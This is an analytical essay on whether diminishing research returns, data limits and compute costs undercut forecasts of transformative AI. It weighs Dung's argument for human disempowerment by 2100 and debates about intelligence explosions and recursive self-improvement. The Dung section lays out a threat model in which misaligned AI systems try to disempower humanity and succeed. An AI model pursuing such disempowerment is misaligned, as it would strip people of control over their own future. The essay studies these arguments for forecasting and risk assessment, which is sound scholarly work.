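# Diminishing returns and scaling limits as objections to near-term transformative AI

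## The claim that transformative AI is near, and what an objection must show

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some philosophers, forecasters and AI developers expect it within decades, and a few expect it within years. Much of the interest in when it will arrive comes from worry that such a powerful technology might escape human control. Critics of the forecasts often reply that progress will run into diminishing returns first. They argue that research yields less for each unit of effort, training text is running short, each new model costs more than the last, and extra computing power brings smaller gains.

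A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes what a system can do, regardless of its effect on the world. It usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, though authors set different thresholds. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the term loosely for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. They leave open whether AGI would transform society at all. For instance, an AGI that cost more to run than the people it replaced might change little.

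### Dung's argument

The philosopher Dung (2025), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives the worry about risk an unusually explicit form. He concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and he gets there from five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI by then, someone will build it.
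3. If someone builds it, at least some of these systems will be misaligned, meaning that they do not try to do what their designers want.
4. If there are misaligned systems with this power, some of them will try to disempower humanity.
5. If they try, they will succeed by 2100.

Humanity is permanently disempowered if it can never again determine its own future. Extinction would count, and so would living under AI the way chimpanzees live under humans.

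The argument is deductively valid, so a reader who accepts all five premises must accept the conclusion. Dung also offers a probabilistic reading, on which the probability that all the premises are true is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. If a reader gives premise 1 a probability of one half, that bound cannot exceed one half, however sure she is of the other premises. Doubts about the pace of AI mainly concern premise 1.

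Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense. An AI is capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried, not if it would merely have a fair chance. He gives the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is capable of beating him even though Carlsen might choose to lose. Likewise, humanity is capable of building a certain kind of AI by 2100 if that AI would come about given enough effort from states, companies and individuals to build it and little enough effort to stop it.

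Premise 1 leaves open whether anyone will make the effort. Dung argues under premise 2 that someone will, citing commercial and military incentives and the growing number of actors who could do the work. A scientific barrier that no amount of effort could overcome would refute premise 1, but a treaty against advanced AI would not.

Premise 1 does not require AGI either. Dung defines AGI a little more strictly than usual, as AI superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities. He thinks many kinds of "powerful AI" would be enough, meaning AI that surpasses humans in some domains that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Showing only that AI will stay clumsy at some ordinary human tasks therefore does not refute the premise.

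### Training, inference, compute and loss

Dung's evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A procedure then compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Training repeats this step a vast number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an answer token by token, with the parameters fixed.

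Training and inference both take compute, the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) such as multiplying two numbers. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running a few copies of it. Dung therefore argues that whoever has the chips to train a powerful AI will probably also have enough to run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. He counts these numbers, the AI's speed and the ease with which copies could coordinate among the reasons AI short of AGI could still overpower humanity.

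Loss is a model's average prediction error on text, and lower is better. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the error on that token is −ln *p*, and the loss is the average of these errors over many tokens:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ

If a model gave the right token a probability of one half, its error is 0.69. If it gave a probability of one tenth, its error is 2.30. The loss is the average error, here 1.50. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 4.5, equivalent to choosing at random among four or five equally likely tokens. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has released the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

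### Why Dung accepts premise 1

His case rests on the hypothesis that present methods, perhaps with moderate adjustments, can lead to AGI. The first support for it is the scaling laws, fitted formulas relating a model's loss to its size, training data and compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as any one of these grows, provided the other two do not limit performance.

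That regularity covers only next-token prediction, and Dung grants that nobody can use it to predict improvements in other capacities. He therefore also points out that larger models performed better on virtually every interesting benchmark and gained abilities that smaller models lacked. One example is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a new kind of task from a few examples without further training. Dung knows of no important capacity that fails to improve with scale. He also judges that OpenAI's GPT-1 was much further from GPT-4 than GPT-4 is from human-level reasoning. He concludes that scaling to AGI is "arguably" the best supported hypothesis at present.

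To show that enough scaling is possible in the time, Dung relies on a projection by Ajeya Cotra, who extrapolated the falling price of computing power and the increase in spending on it as the economy grows and has more use for AI. She estimates that the compute available for training a frontier model will grow by about ten orders of magnitude (ten-billion-fold) between 2025 and 2100.

Spread evenly over 75 years, that is growth of about 36% a year, which is modest by recent standards. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises an essay on the road beyond AGI by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, who puts the growth of effective compute over the past decade at tenfold a year or more. Effective compute also counts better algorithms, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. But Genewein puts the gain from training algorithms at three- to sixfold a year. If effective compute grows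 tenfold, that leaves growth of roughly 1.7- to 3.3-fold a year from hardware and spending, which is still faster than 36%.

Dung calls this reasoning tentative. He adds that other breakthroughs may come if scaling falls short, and that more years remain until 2100 than the field of AI had existed when he wrote. His argument also doesn't depend on the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will accelerate until it is far more intelligent than humans, because slow and continuous progress would be enough.

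### What "near-term" means

Dung chose 2100 as a compromise, because a later year would make the argument more plausible and an earlier one would make it more pressing. Children born today are likely to live to see the outcome. Joseph Carlsmith's earlier, similar argument for existential risk used 2070, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023).

Forecasters in and around the AI industry usually mean a much closer date, around 2030 or sooner. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI could appear by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports that he uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

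Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) considers the 2027 date somewhat less likely than not, and notes that by "timelines" people may mean the time until the arrival of a certain capability, a physical effect on the world, or the moment after which human decisions no longer matter.

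Forecast dates for AGI vary considerably with the definition used. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in his yearly *State of AI* report without defining the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with the LEAP panel of experts and experienced forecasters, which does define it. According to Lee, the panel's definition requires AI to outperform top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast is 2050.

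A slowdown can refute the claim about 2030 and leave the claim about 2100 alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI able to disempower humanity needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the largest training runs at the end of 2026. (Nobody knows the real figure, or whether compute alone would do it.) The date then depends on the rate of growth:

| Growth in effective compute | Years to a 10,000-fold increase | Date reached |
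|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 4 | about 2030 |
| Twofold a year | 13 | about 2040 |
| 36% a year | 30 | about 2057 |
| 13% a year | 75 | just after 2100 |

A fall from tenfold to twofold growth would be a drastic slowdown and would undermine confident predictions of AGI by 2030, but Dung could accept it without revising his argument.

The distant date has its own weakness, because long forecasts are hard to support. Fisher and Severini note that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimates of AI's economic effect to ten years. Such caution is a reason to doubt any confident claim about 2100, in either direction, and Dung makes the same point about his critics.

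### Three relations behind one phrase

An input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less output than the one before. Critics of AI forecasts apply the phrase to at least three pairs of inputs and outputs.

One place where returns may diminish is in turning research effort into new ideas. Researchers look for better chips, model designs and training methods. Part of their output is greater algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a fixed level of performance with less compute. Fisher and Severini cite work by economists who find that in many fields the same research effort produces less progress than it used to. If AI research follows this pattern, each equal step forward will need more researchers or more experiments than the last.

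Separately, when a developer keeps the method fixed and adds parameters, data and compute, loss falls, but each equal reduction requires a larger increase in inputs than the one before. By contrast, a shortage of fresh text would stop developers from moving further along the curve that relates data to loss, without changing the curve's shape. Larger models and more compute would then start to reduce loss by less, because the lack of data would limit their effect.

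The next step is from lower loss to useful abilities, such as writing working software or correct proofs. Small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal for long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task of 100 independent steps in about 37% of attempts, and at 99.5% it completes 61%. Lower loss can also bring less useful ability than expected. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google, that benchmark results greatly overstate how well the systems do messy, real work. Inference compute also matters, since a model may solve harder problems when it uses more computation on each answer, with no change in its loss.

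Diminishing returns alone do not imply slower progress from year to year in any of these cases. Suppose output grows with the square root of input, so that doubling output takes four times the input. If input quadruples every year, output still keeps doubling every year. The objector also needs the premise that input will stop growing so fast.

### Stopping, slowing and becoming too expensive

The boldest conclusion is that AI progress stops. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this a technical plateau, in which "scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful", and distinguish it from a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research. To count against Dung's argument, the barrier has to lie below the level at which AI could disempower humanity and hold until 2100. It also has to apply to more than one method. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating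 progress, agrees that single technologies level off in an S-shaped curve, but expects a new technology to take over from each exhausted one.

A critic may claim only that progress slows. Fisher and Severini imagine three futures, which differ in how fast innovations arrive compared with the bottlenecks that hold them up. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, growth feeds on itself and ends in a singularity. If bottlenecks outpace innovations, the result is stagnation. If the two keep pace with each other, the result is a steady state in which technology continues to advance. An argument that rules out the singularity may therefore leave the steady state possible, and AI could still cross Dung's threshold this century in that future.

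The remaining conclusion is that progress becomes too expensive, and its force depends on how the target argument is worded. Carlsmith's premise is that the dangerous systems will become "possible and financially feasible", so a prohibitive price would contradict it. Dung's premise 1 concerns only what humanity could build with enough effort, so a ruinous but payable price would leave it true. That price would instead count against his premise 2, that someone will go ahead. The price could also fall. Genewein projects that, if present trends last, an intellectual task that needs $1 billion of compute today might need $1,000 worth in ten years.

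Like the critics, Genewein lists scarce high-quality data, diminishing returns to larger models and limited physical infrastructure as obstacles to further scaling. The proposed obstacles, and the main reply to one of them, bear on the three relations as follows.

| Mechanism | Relation it bears on | What it would show, if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Rising cost of research progress | Research effort to ideas | Progress slows unless research effort keeps growing |
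| Growth argument against an intelligence explosion | Research effort to ideas | Self-improvement does not keep accelerating |
| Automated research (a reply to critics) | Research effort to ideas | Effort grows fast enough to offset falling returns |
| Flattening of the scaling curves | Training inputs to loss | Equal gains cost more and more |
| Exhaustion of training data | Training inputs to loss | Progress slows, or stops for methods that depend on fresh text |
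| Training costs and limits on chips and power | Training inputs to loss | Further scaling becomes too expensive or physically impossible |
| Gap between test scores and real work | Loss to useful ability | Useful ability lags behind the measured gains |

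## Why research progress costs more over time

Economists often describe the falling yield of research effort by saying that ideas get harder to find. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to catching fish from a deep pond without putting any back. The first fish live in the shallows and bite easily, so each takes minutes to catch. The remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, so catching one takes hours, then days or weeks.

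He gives two examples from outside computing. In the 1950s the American drug regulator approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation. By the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%, so each dollar bought a little over half as much growth as before. The drug figures probably overstate the scarcity of ideas, since the cost of an approval also depends on how much testing the regulator requires.

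### Two causes

The simplest explanation is that researchers pursue the easiest and most promising ideas first, which leaves the harder ones to their successors. Thorstad stresses that this pattern comes from the problem rather than from the people working on it, so a new kind of researcher would face it too.

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another cause, the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. They can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise more narrowly, which means it takes a larger team to cover the same ground. Both increase the working time each new idea takes, even if there are still plenty of ideas left to find. Thorstad grants that AI would have an advantage here, because it is good at holding large amounts of knowledge. How much automated researchers could help therefore depends partly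 on which cause matters more, and the figures for drugs and farming do not distinguish between the two.

### The growth law

Charles Jones, a different economist, proposed in 1995 the equation that most of this literature uses. He meant it for the productivity of a whole economy, but others have since applied it to single technologies such as computer hardware, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain. It can be written as:

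dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology, for instance the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- R is the research effort at that moment, for instance the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ measures how much is gained by adding researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
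- β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances.

The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep the technology growing by the same percentage forever, whatever level it has already reached. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model had this property. If β is positive, each doubling of A divides the growth rate from a given research effort by 2^β. A negative β would mean that earlier discoveries make later ones easier on balance.

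Suppose now that β is positive and the technology grows at a steady rate. Then R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of R and the second at β times the growth rate of A, so:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Steady progress therefore requires steadily rising effort. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. When effort grows at a constant rate, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, so r is also the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

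If a technology's λ and β both equal 1, then r is 1, and the technology can improve by 40% a year indefinitely as long as effort also rises 40% a year. If effort stops rising, the technology gains the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of its current level.

| Years from start | Level if effort rises 40% a year | Level if effort stays flat | Growth in the following year if effort stays flat |
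|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 40% |
| 5 | 538 | 300 | 13% |
| 10 | 2,893 | 500 | 8% |
| 20 | 83,668 | 900 | 4% |

The growth rate in the last column tends towards zero, but the level never stops rising.

### What Bloom and colleagues found

Romer's model implies that doubling the number of researchers should double the rate of growth. Charles Jones pointed out that research effort had increased enormously while growth had not. Defenders of the model replied that the extra researchers might be spread over a growing number of products, leaving the effort per product and its results unchanged. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested that reply by looking at individual products.

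"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If a company spends $500 million and a skilled worker earns $100,000, the company has 5,000 effective researchers. This is also meant to correct for differences in talent, assuming that weaker researchers earn less and so add less to the total. Research productivity is then the technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers.

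The most striking case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35% a year. That rate held from 1971 to 2014, but achieving it in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold.

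Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in farming and medicine too. Crop yields kept rising, but research effort rose faster than the growth it produced. In medicine they counted the years of life saved by lower death rates from particular diseases. Research productivity for heart disease and various cancers fell by factors of between 1.2 and 25.3, according to *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a 2021 critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues.

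Bloom and colleagues measured progress in the American economy as a whole by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot account for. On this measure, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. They concluded that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

### Why chips are also the encouraging case

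Moore's law held for 43 years despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity, because the industry kept adding researchers, and it did not have to add them very fast. Over that period the transistor count doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. That is about 5 doublings of the transistor count per doubling of effort, so r is about 5. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

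Returns to research effort look far lower for the whole economy than for transistor counts. Effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.3% a year. If productivity grows by 1% to 2% a year in return, then r, the number of doublings in output per doubling of research effort, is between about 0.2 and 0.4. A doubling of effort therefore came with less than half a doubling of the economy's productivity, compared with about five doublings of the transistor count.

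So we can infer little about the pace of AI just from the claim that ideas get harder to find. The claim is true of both chips and the economy, yet their values of r differ more than tenfold. We can't determine r for AI software from either value.

The comparison also depends on the choice of A, because r changes with it. If a chip's practical value grew only with the square root of its transistor count, r for chips would be about 2.5 measured by value instead of 5 measured by transistor count, even though the history of research is the same. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that eventually grows exponentially when effort does. This rules out some measures but cannot decide between a quantity and its square root. A high r for transistor count therefore does not necessarily mean a high r for what people can do with chips.

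### Disputes over the measurements

Much of the criticism concerns what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues show that if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in chips would have *risen* about 64,000-fold, because the industry was adding transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

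In their reply, which Guzey and colleagues published with the critique, Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards, and they claim that such growth is getting harder to sustain. Percentage growth seems the right measure for judging AI forecasts, since these usually extend percentage trends such as the yearly growth of effective compute. Guzey and colleagues themselves say that the form of an idea is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth.

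Guzey and colleagues have a better case against the comparison between fields. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life rather than percentages, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that if the unit is chosen to fit the past pace of progress, measured output will look roughly constant whatever happens, and any increase in researchers will appear as a fall in their productivity. They calculate that medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold if ideas add a fixed percentage to life expectancy, but rose 1.2-fold if each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. Bloom and colleagues reply that straight-line growth strengthens their point, since it already means a falling percentage growth rate. This answers the objection as far as exponential growth goes, but the size of the decline in medicine still can't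 be compared with that in chips.

The figure for the whole economy is the least reliable. American total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip went from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose 16%. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled. Guzey and colleagues conclude that the statistic is useless as a measure of innovation. Even if that is too harsh, the 41-fold decline is weak evidence, and so is an r calculated from the same data. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also disputes the common view that productivity growth in rich countries slowed over the past fifty years because of a shortage of good ideas.

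Research effort is also hard to count. The 18-fold figure includes all research by important chip companies, much of which has little to do with putting more transistors on a chip. When Bloom and colleagues left out research unrelated to semiconductors, the increase was only 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half the remaining work was on other uses of semiconductors, which reduces the increase to 4-fold. They also suppose that the average researcher's productivity fell to a quarter of its earlier level as talent moved into software, which eliminates the increase. They present this as a robustness test and say they find a constant number of researchers implausible. Bloom and colleagues make the same point in their reply, asking whether anyone really believes that the effective number of researchers behind Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

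If effort grew less, each doubling of it produced more progress, so these corrections do not help a critic who expects AI to slow down. The value of r for chips would be about 7 if effort rose only 8-fold, and about 11 if it rose 4-fold.

Other errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A count of researchers in one field can miss discoveries borrowed from neighbouring fields and improvements in equipment. Erdil and colleagues point out that some progress in software may come from more computing power for experiments. If these uncounted inputs grew faster than the number of researchers, the true r is lower than the estimate. This problem led Bloom and colleagues to give up on including the falling price of light, because they could not assemble all the research behind it, from electric generators to LEDs.

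Erdil and colleagues consider dividing one growth rate by the other suitable only for rough estimates. The method is exact only when growth is in a steady state, and a field whose funding has recently jumped may be far from one. They also report that in many practical cases, no available measure of effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Nobody believes that assumption, but the result shows how poorly the data constrain r, even to the nearest whole number.

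In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence published by the OECD, Clancy finds considerable consensus about what the data show, despite intense debate. Within a given field, constant effort does not usually produce a constant percentage rate of progress. This is less certain across fields, because new technologies replace exhausted ones. Someone studying vacuum tubes would not have predicted the transistor. Nicholas Bloom himself has said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear to make up for it.

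### What happens if effort stops growing

Research effort cannot grow faster than the rest of the economy indefinitely, at least while people do the research. Charles Jones argues that American growth has run above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because the world devoted a rising share of its resources to research and workers became better educated. Growth at the technological frontier could therefore slow markedly. He also sees forces that could speed it up. Countries such as China and India have many talented people who never had the chance to become researchers, barriers have kept many women from inventing, and AI might one day assist researchers or replace them.

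How much a halt in effort would matter again depends on β. With constant effort, the growth law gives the level after *t* years as:

A(t) = A(0) · (1 + β·g·t)^(1/β)

where *g* is the growth rate at the moment when effort stops rising. Take two technologies that are both growing at 35% a year, and let λ be 1 for each. If r is 1, the technology improves 4.5-fold in the next ten years. If r is 5, as for chips, it improves about 14-fold, compared with about 33-fold had effort kept growing. Over longer periods the gap becomes enormous. A 10,000-fold improvement would take about 76 years in the second case and nearly 29,000 years in the first.

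This arithmetic assumes that β stays constant over the whole range, and many forecasters expect physical limits to end Moore's law in any case. But it shows why the amount of improvement still needed matters so much. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. He directs the argument at claims that AI will improve by many orders of magnitude, and Dung's first premise requires that much improvement only if AI able to disempower humanity is that far beyond current systems.

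## The growth argument against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) traces the basic idea to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

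Thorstad uses a definition from a 2012 anthology, in which a singularity hypothesis identifies a quantity and predicts that its growth will accelerate, leading to a discontinuity in human history. Here the quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems, which grows through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The discontinuity is the point after which humanity's fate depends on these systems. Advocates usually place that point far above human-level intelligence. Two of them, Loosemore and Goertzel, set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence.

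Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines will come near the human level, both of which some critics deny. He disputes only the predicted growth.

### Four kinds of growth

Whether growth is accelerating depends on how one measures it. A quantity that doubles every year gains more units each year, so its absolute growth accelerates, but its relative growth stays at 100% a year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the main possibilities with one equation, which in slightly different notation is:

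dA/dt = k · A^p

A is the level of capability, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly the present level affects the speed of further progress.

- If p is 0, the same amount arrives each year and growth is linear.
- If p is 1, the same percentage arrives each year and growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising and growth is hyperbolic. The curve then passes every finite level before a fixed date.

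Logistic growth has an extra term, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The second term is tiny at first, so the curve looks exponential, but the term grows to equal the first as A approaches the ceiling K. In the table below, all four quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year. The hyperbolic one has p = 2, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 10.

| Years from start | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
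|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | infinite | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.4 | – | 5.1 |
| 50 | 6 | 148 | – | 9.7 |

Exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

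Thorstad stresses that the growth has to be sustained, and uses world population as a warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and some models of the period treated that rise as hyperbolic. A famous one from 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The exponential and logistic columns in the table barely differ for the first ten years, which shows why such mistakes are easy to make.

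However, reading the models too literally would be unfair. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes intelligence will become infinite. A hyperbola can describe part of a process well and then stop fitting, as an exponential often does. Thorstad and the advocates disagree about how far up the curve the hyperbola could keep fitting well.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the intelligence explosion hypothesis. It is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find. A single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. Resources are finite and the laws of physics limit hardware. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

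Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, the probability a reasonable person would give it before looking at the specific evidence. Suppose someone starts by giving the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion a 1 in 1,000 chance. To reach even odds, she needs evidence about 1,000 times more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Showing that an explosion is physically possible, or telling a plausible story about how one might begin, falls far short of that. Thorstad concludes that low confidence is appropriate until advocates produce much better evidence, though he does not claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible.

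The demand for extraordinary evidence seems right for a prediction of sustained hyperbolic growth over several orders of magnitude, which has few if any precedents. But Thorstad does not say how low the prior should be, and a more modest prediction would start with a higher prior and need less evidence.

The choice of scale also complicates the arguments on both sides. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. Nobody has settled which scale is natural for intelligence in general, so it is hard to say whether a given rate of growth is extraordinary. Predictions of infinite growth by a fixed date are less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its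 logarithm.

### One bottleneck is enough

Thorstad borrows his bottleneck argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose that a computation takes 100 minutes and that programmers find a way to do nine-tenths of the work instantly. The remaining tenth still takes 10 minutes, so the whole computation runs only ten times faster. In general, if a share q of the work becomes f times faster, the overall gain is:

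speed-up = 1 / ((1 − q) + q/f)

If the accelerated share q is 0.9, speeding it up by a factor f of 10 makes the whole 5.3 times as fast, and an f of 100 makes it 9.2 times as fast. No value of f makes the whole more than 10 times as fast.

Thorstad expects AI research to contain such slow steps. Even if software improved quickly, people would have to mine materials, build factories and generate power before better hardware could run. Software may also have limits, since researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades, and some of these may already be close to their best possible performance.

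As long as the slow tenth of the work stays slow, research can speed up at most tenfold. That would still fit a decade of research into a year.

The slow tenth may also shrink, because a research team can sometimes replace a scarce input with more of a plentiful one, whereas a computation has to go through all its steps. Researchers who are short of compute, for example, might spend longer working out which experiments to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) proves that an explosion requires compute and research labour to be good substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, adding millions of AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips soon achieves little.

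Ord identifies another bottleneck in the feedback loop, the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to design, train and test its successor. For capability to become infinite by a fixed date, infinitely many generations have to fit in before that date, so the generation time has to fall rapidly towards zero. Larger gains per generation cannot make up for a generation time that falls too slowly. If each generation squared the capability of the last, capability would go from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. The percentage growth would rise without limit, but capability would still be finite after any finite number of generations.

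A simple model proposed by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 shows what a minimum generation time would do. In his model, AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years and the second takes one, speed becomes infinite after four years. This assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research, which was not true of Moore's law. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed rises 16-fold in the first 45 months and then doubles every three months. It passes a thousandfold after a little over five years, compared with just under four years without the minimum.

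Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. He suggests progress might first speed up as AI takes over the research, then continue at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off at a ceiling. Bottlenecks of this kind are a strong objection to Bostrom's 18-month curve but are compatible with a few years of very rapid progress.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers defends the hypothesis with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a system that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 73 such generations, intelligence has grown a thousandfold, and this happens quickly if the generations are short.

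The word "always" is essential because if each generation's percentage gain were nine-tenths of the previous one (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence would never exceed about 2.7 times its starting level.

Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

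Thorstad objects that this example samples a single point on a long curve. Sceptics can agree that returns were high at that point and still expect them to fall later. The point is also unusually favourable, because the easy discoveries in computing were still available in Turing's day. This objection seems decisive against the example. Ord supports it more generally by showing that returns over a finite period can never settle whether a process will end in a singularity. The same caution applies to critics who extend past declines in research productivity far into the future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that fast progress is also not a reliable sign that AI has started to drive its own improvement.

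Thorstad also objects that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but Turing's machines arguably could not design anything, and Turing's own design ability may have been far above average.

Part of this objection is out of date, because machines can now do some design work. Ord lists several contributions AI has made to AI research, including a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices and code for new AI systems. It is still an open question whether machines' design ability rises in proportion to their intelligence, and the Turing example does not help answer it.

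### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a more detailed argument. He divides the effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality, by the difficulty of improving it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If AI does the design work and its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I, then the kind of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes as I rises.

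| Recalcitrance | Rate of change in I | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Linear |
| Stays constant | Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Proportional to I² | Hyperbolic |

Bostrom therefore needs recalcitrance to fall as AI improves, or at least to stay low. Thorstad finds most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting this plausible but too weak. If the first human-level AI is a computer emulation of a brain, for instance, programmers might quickly find ways to simplify it, but Bostrom accepts that such improvements may soon reach diminishing returns. An AI might also learn from the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and has gained only limited abilities from it. More powerful hardware would help too, though decades of rapid hardware growth have not caused an explosion.

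Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, or that AI might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad replies that these suggestions merely restate the hypothesis, because Bostrom gives no evidence that either will happen.

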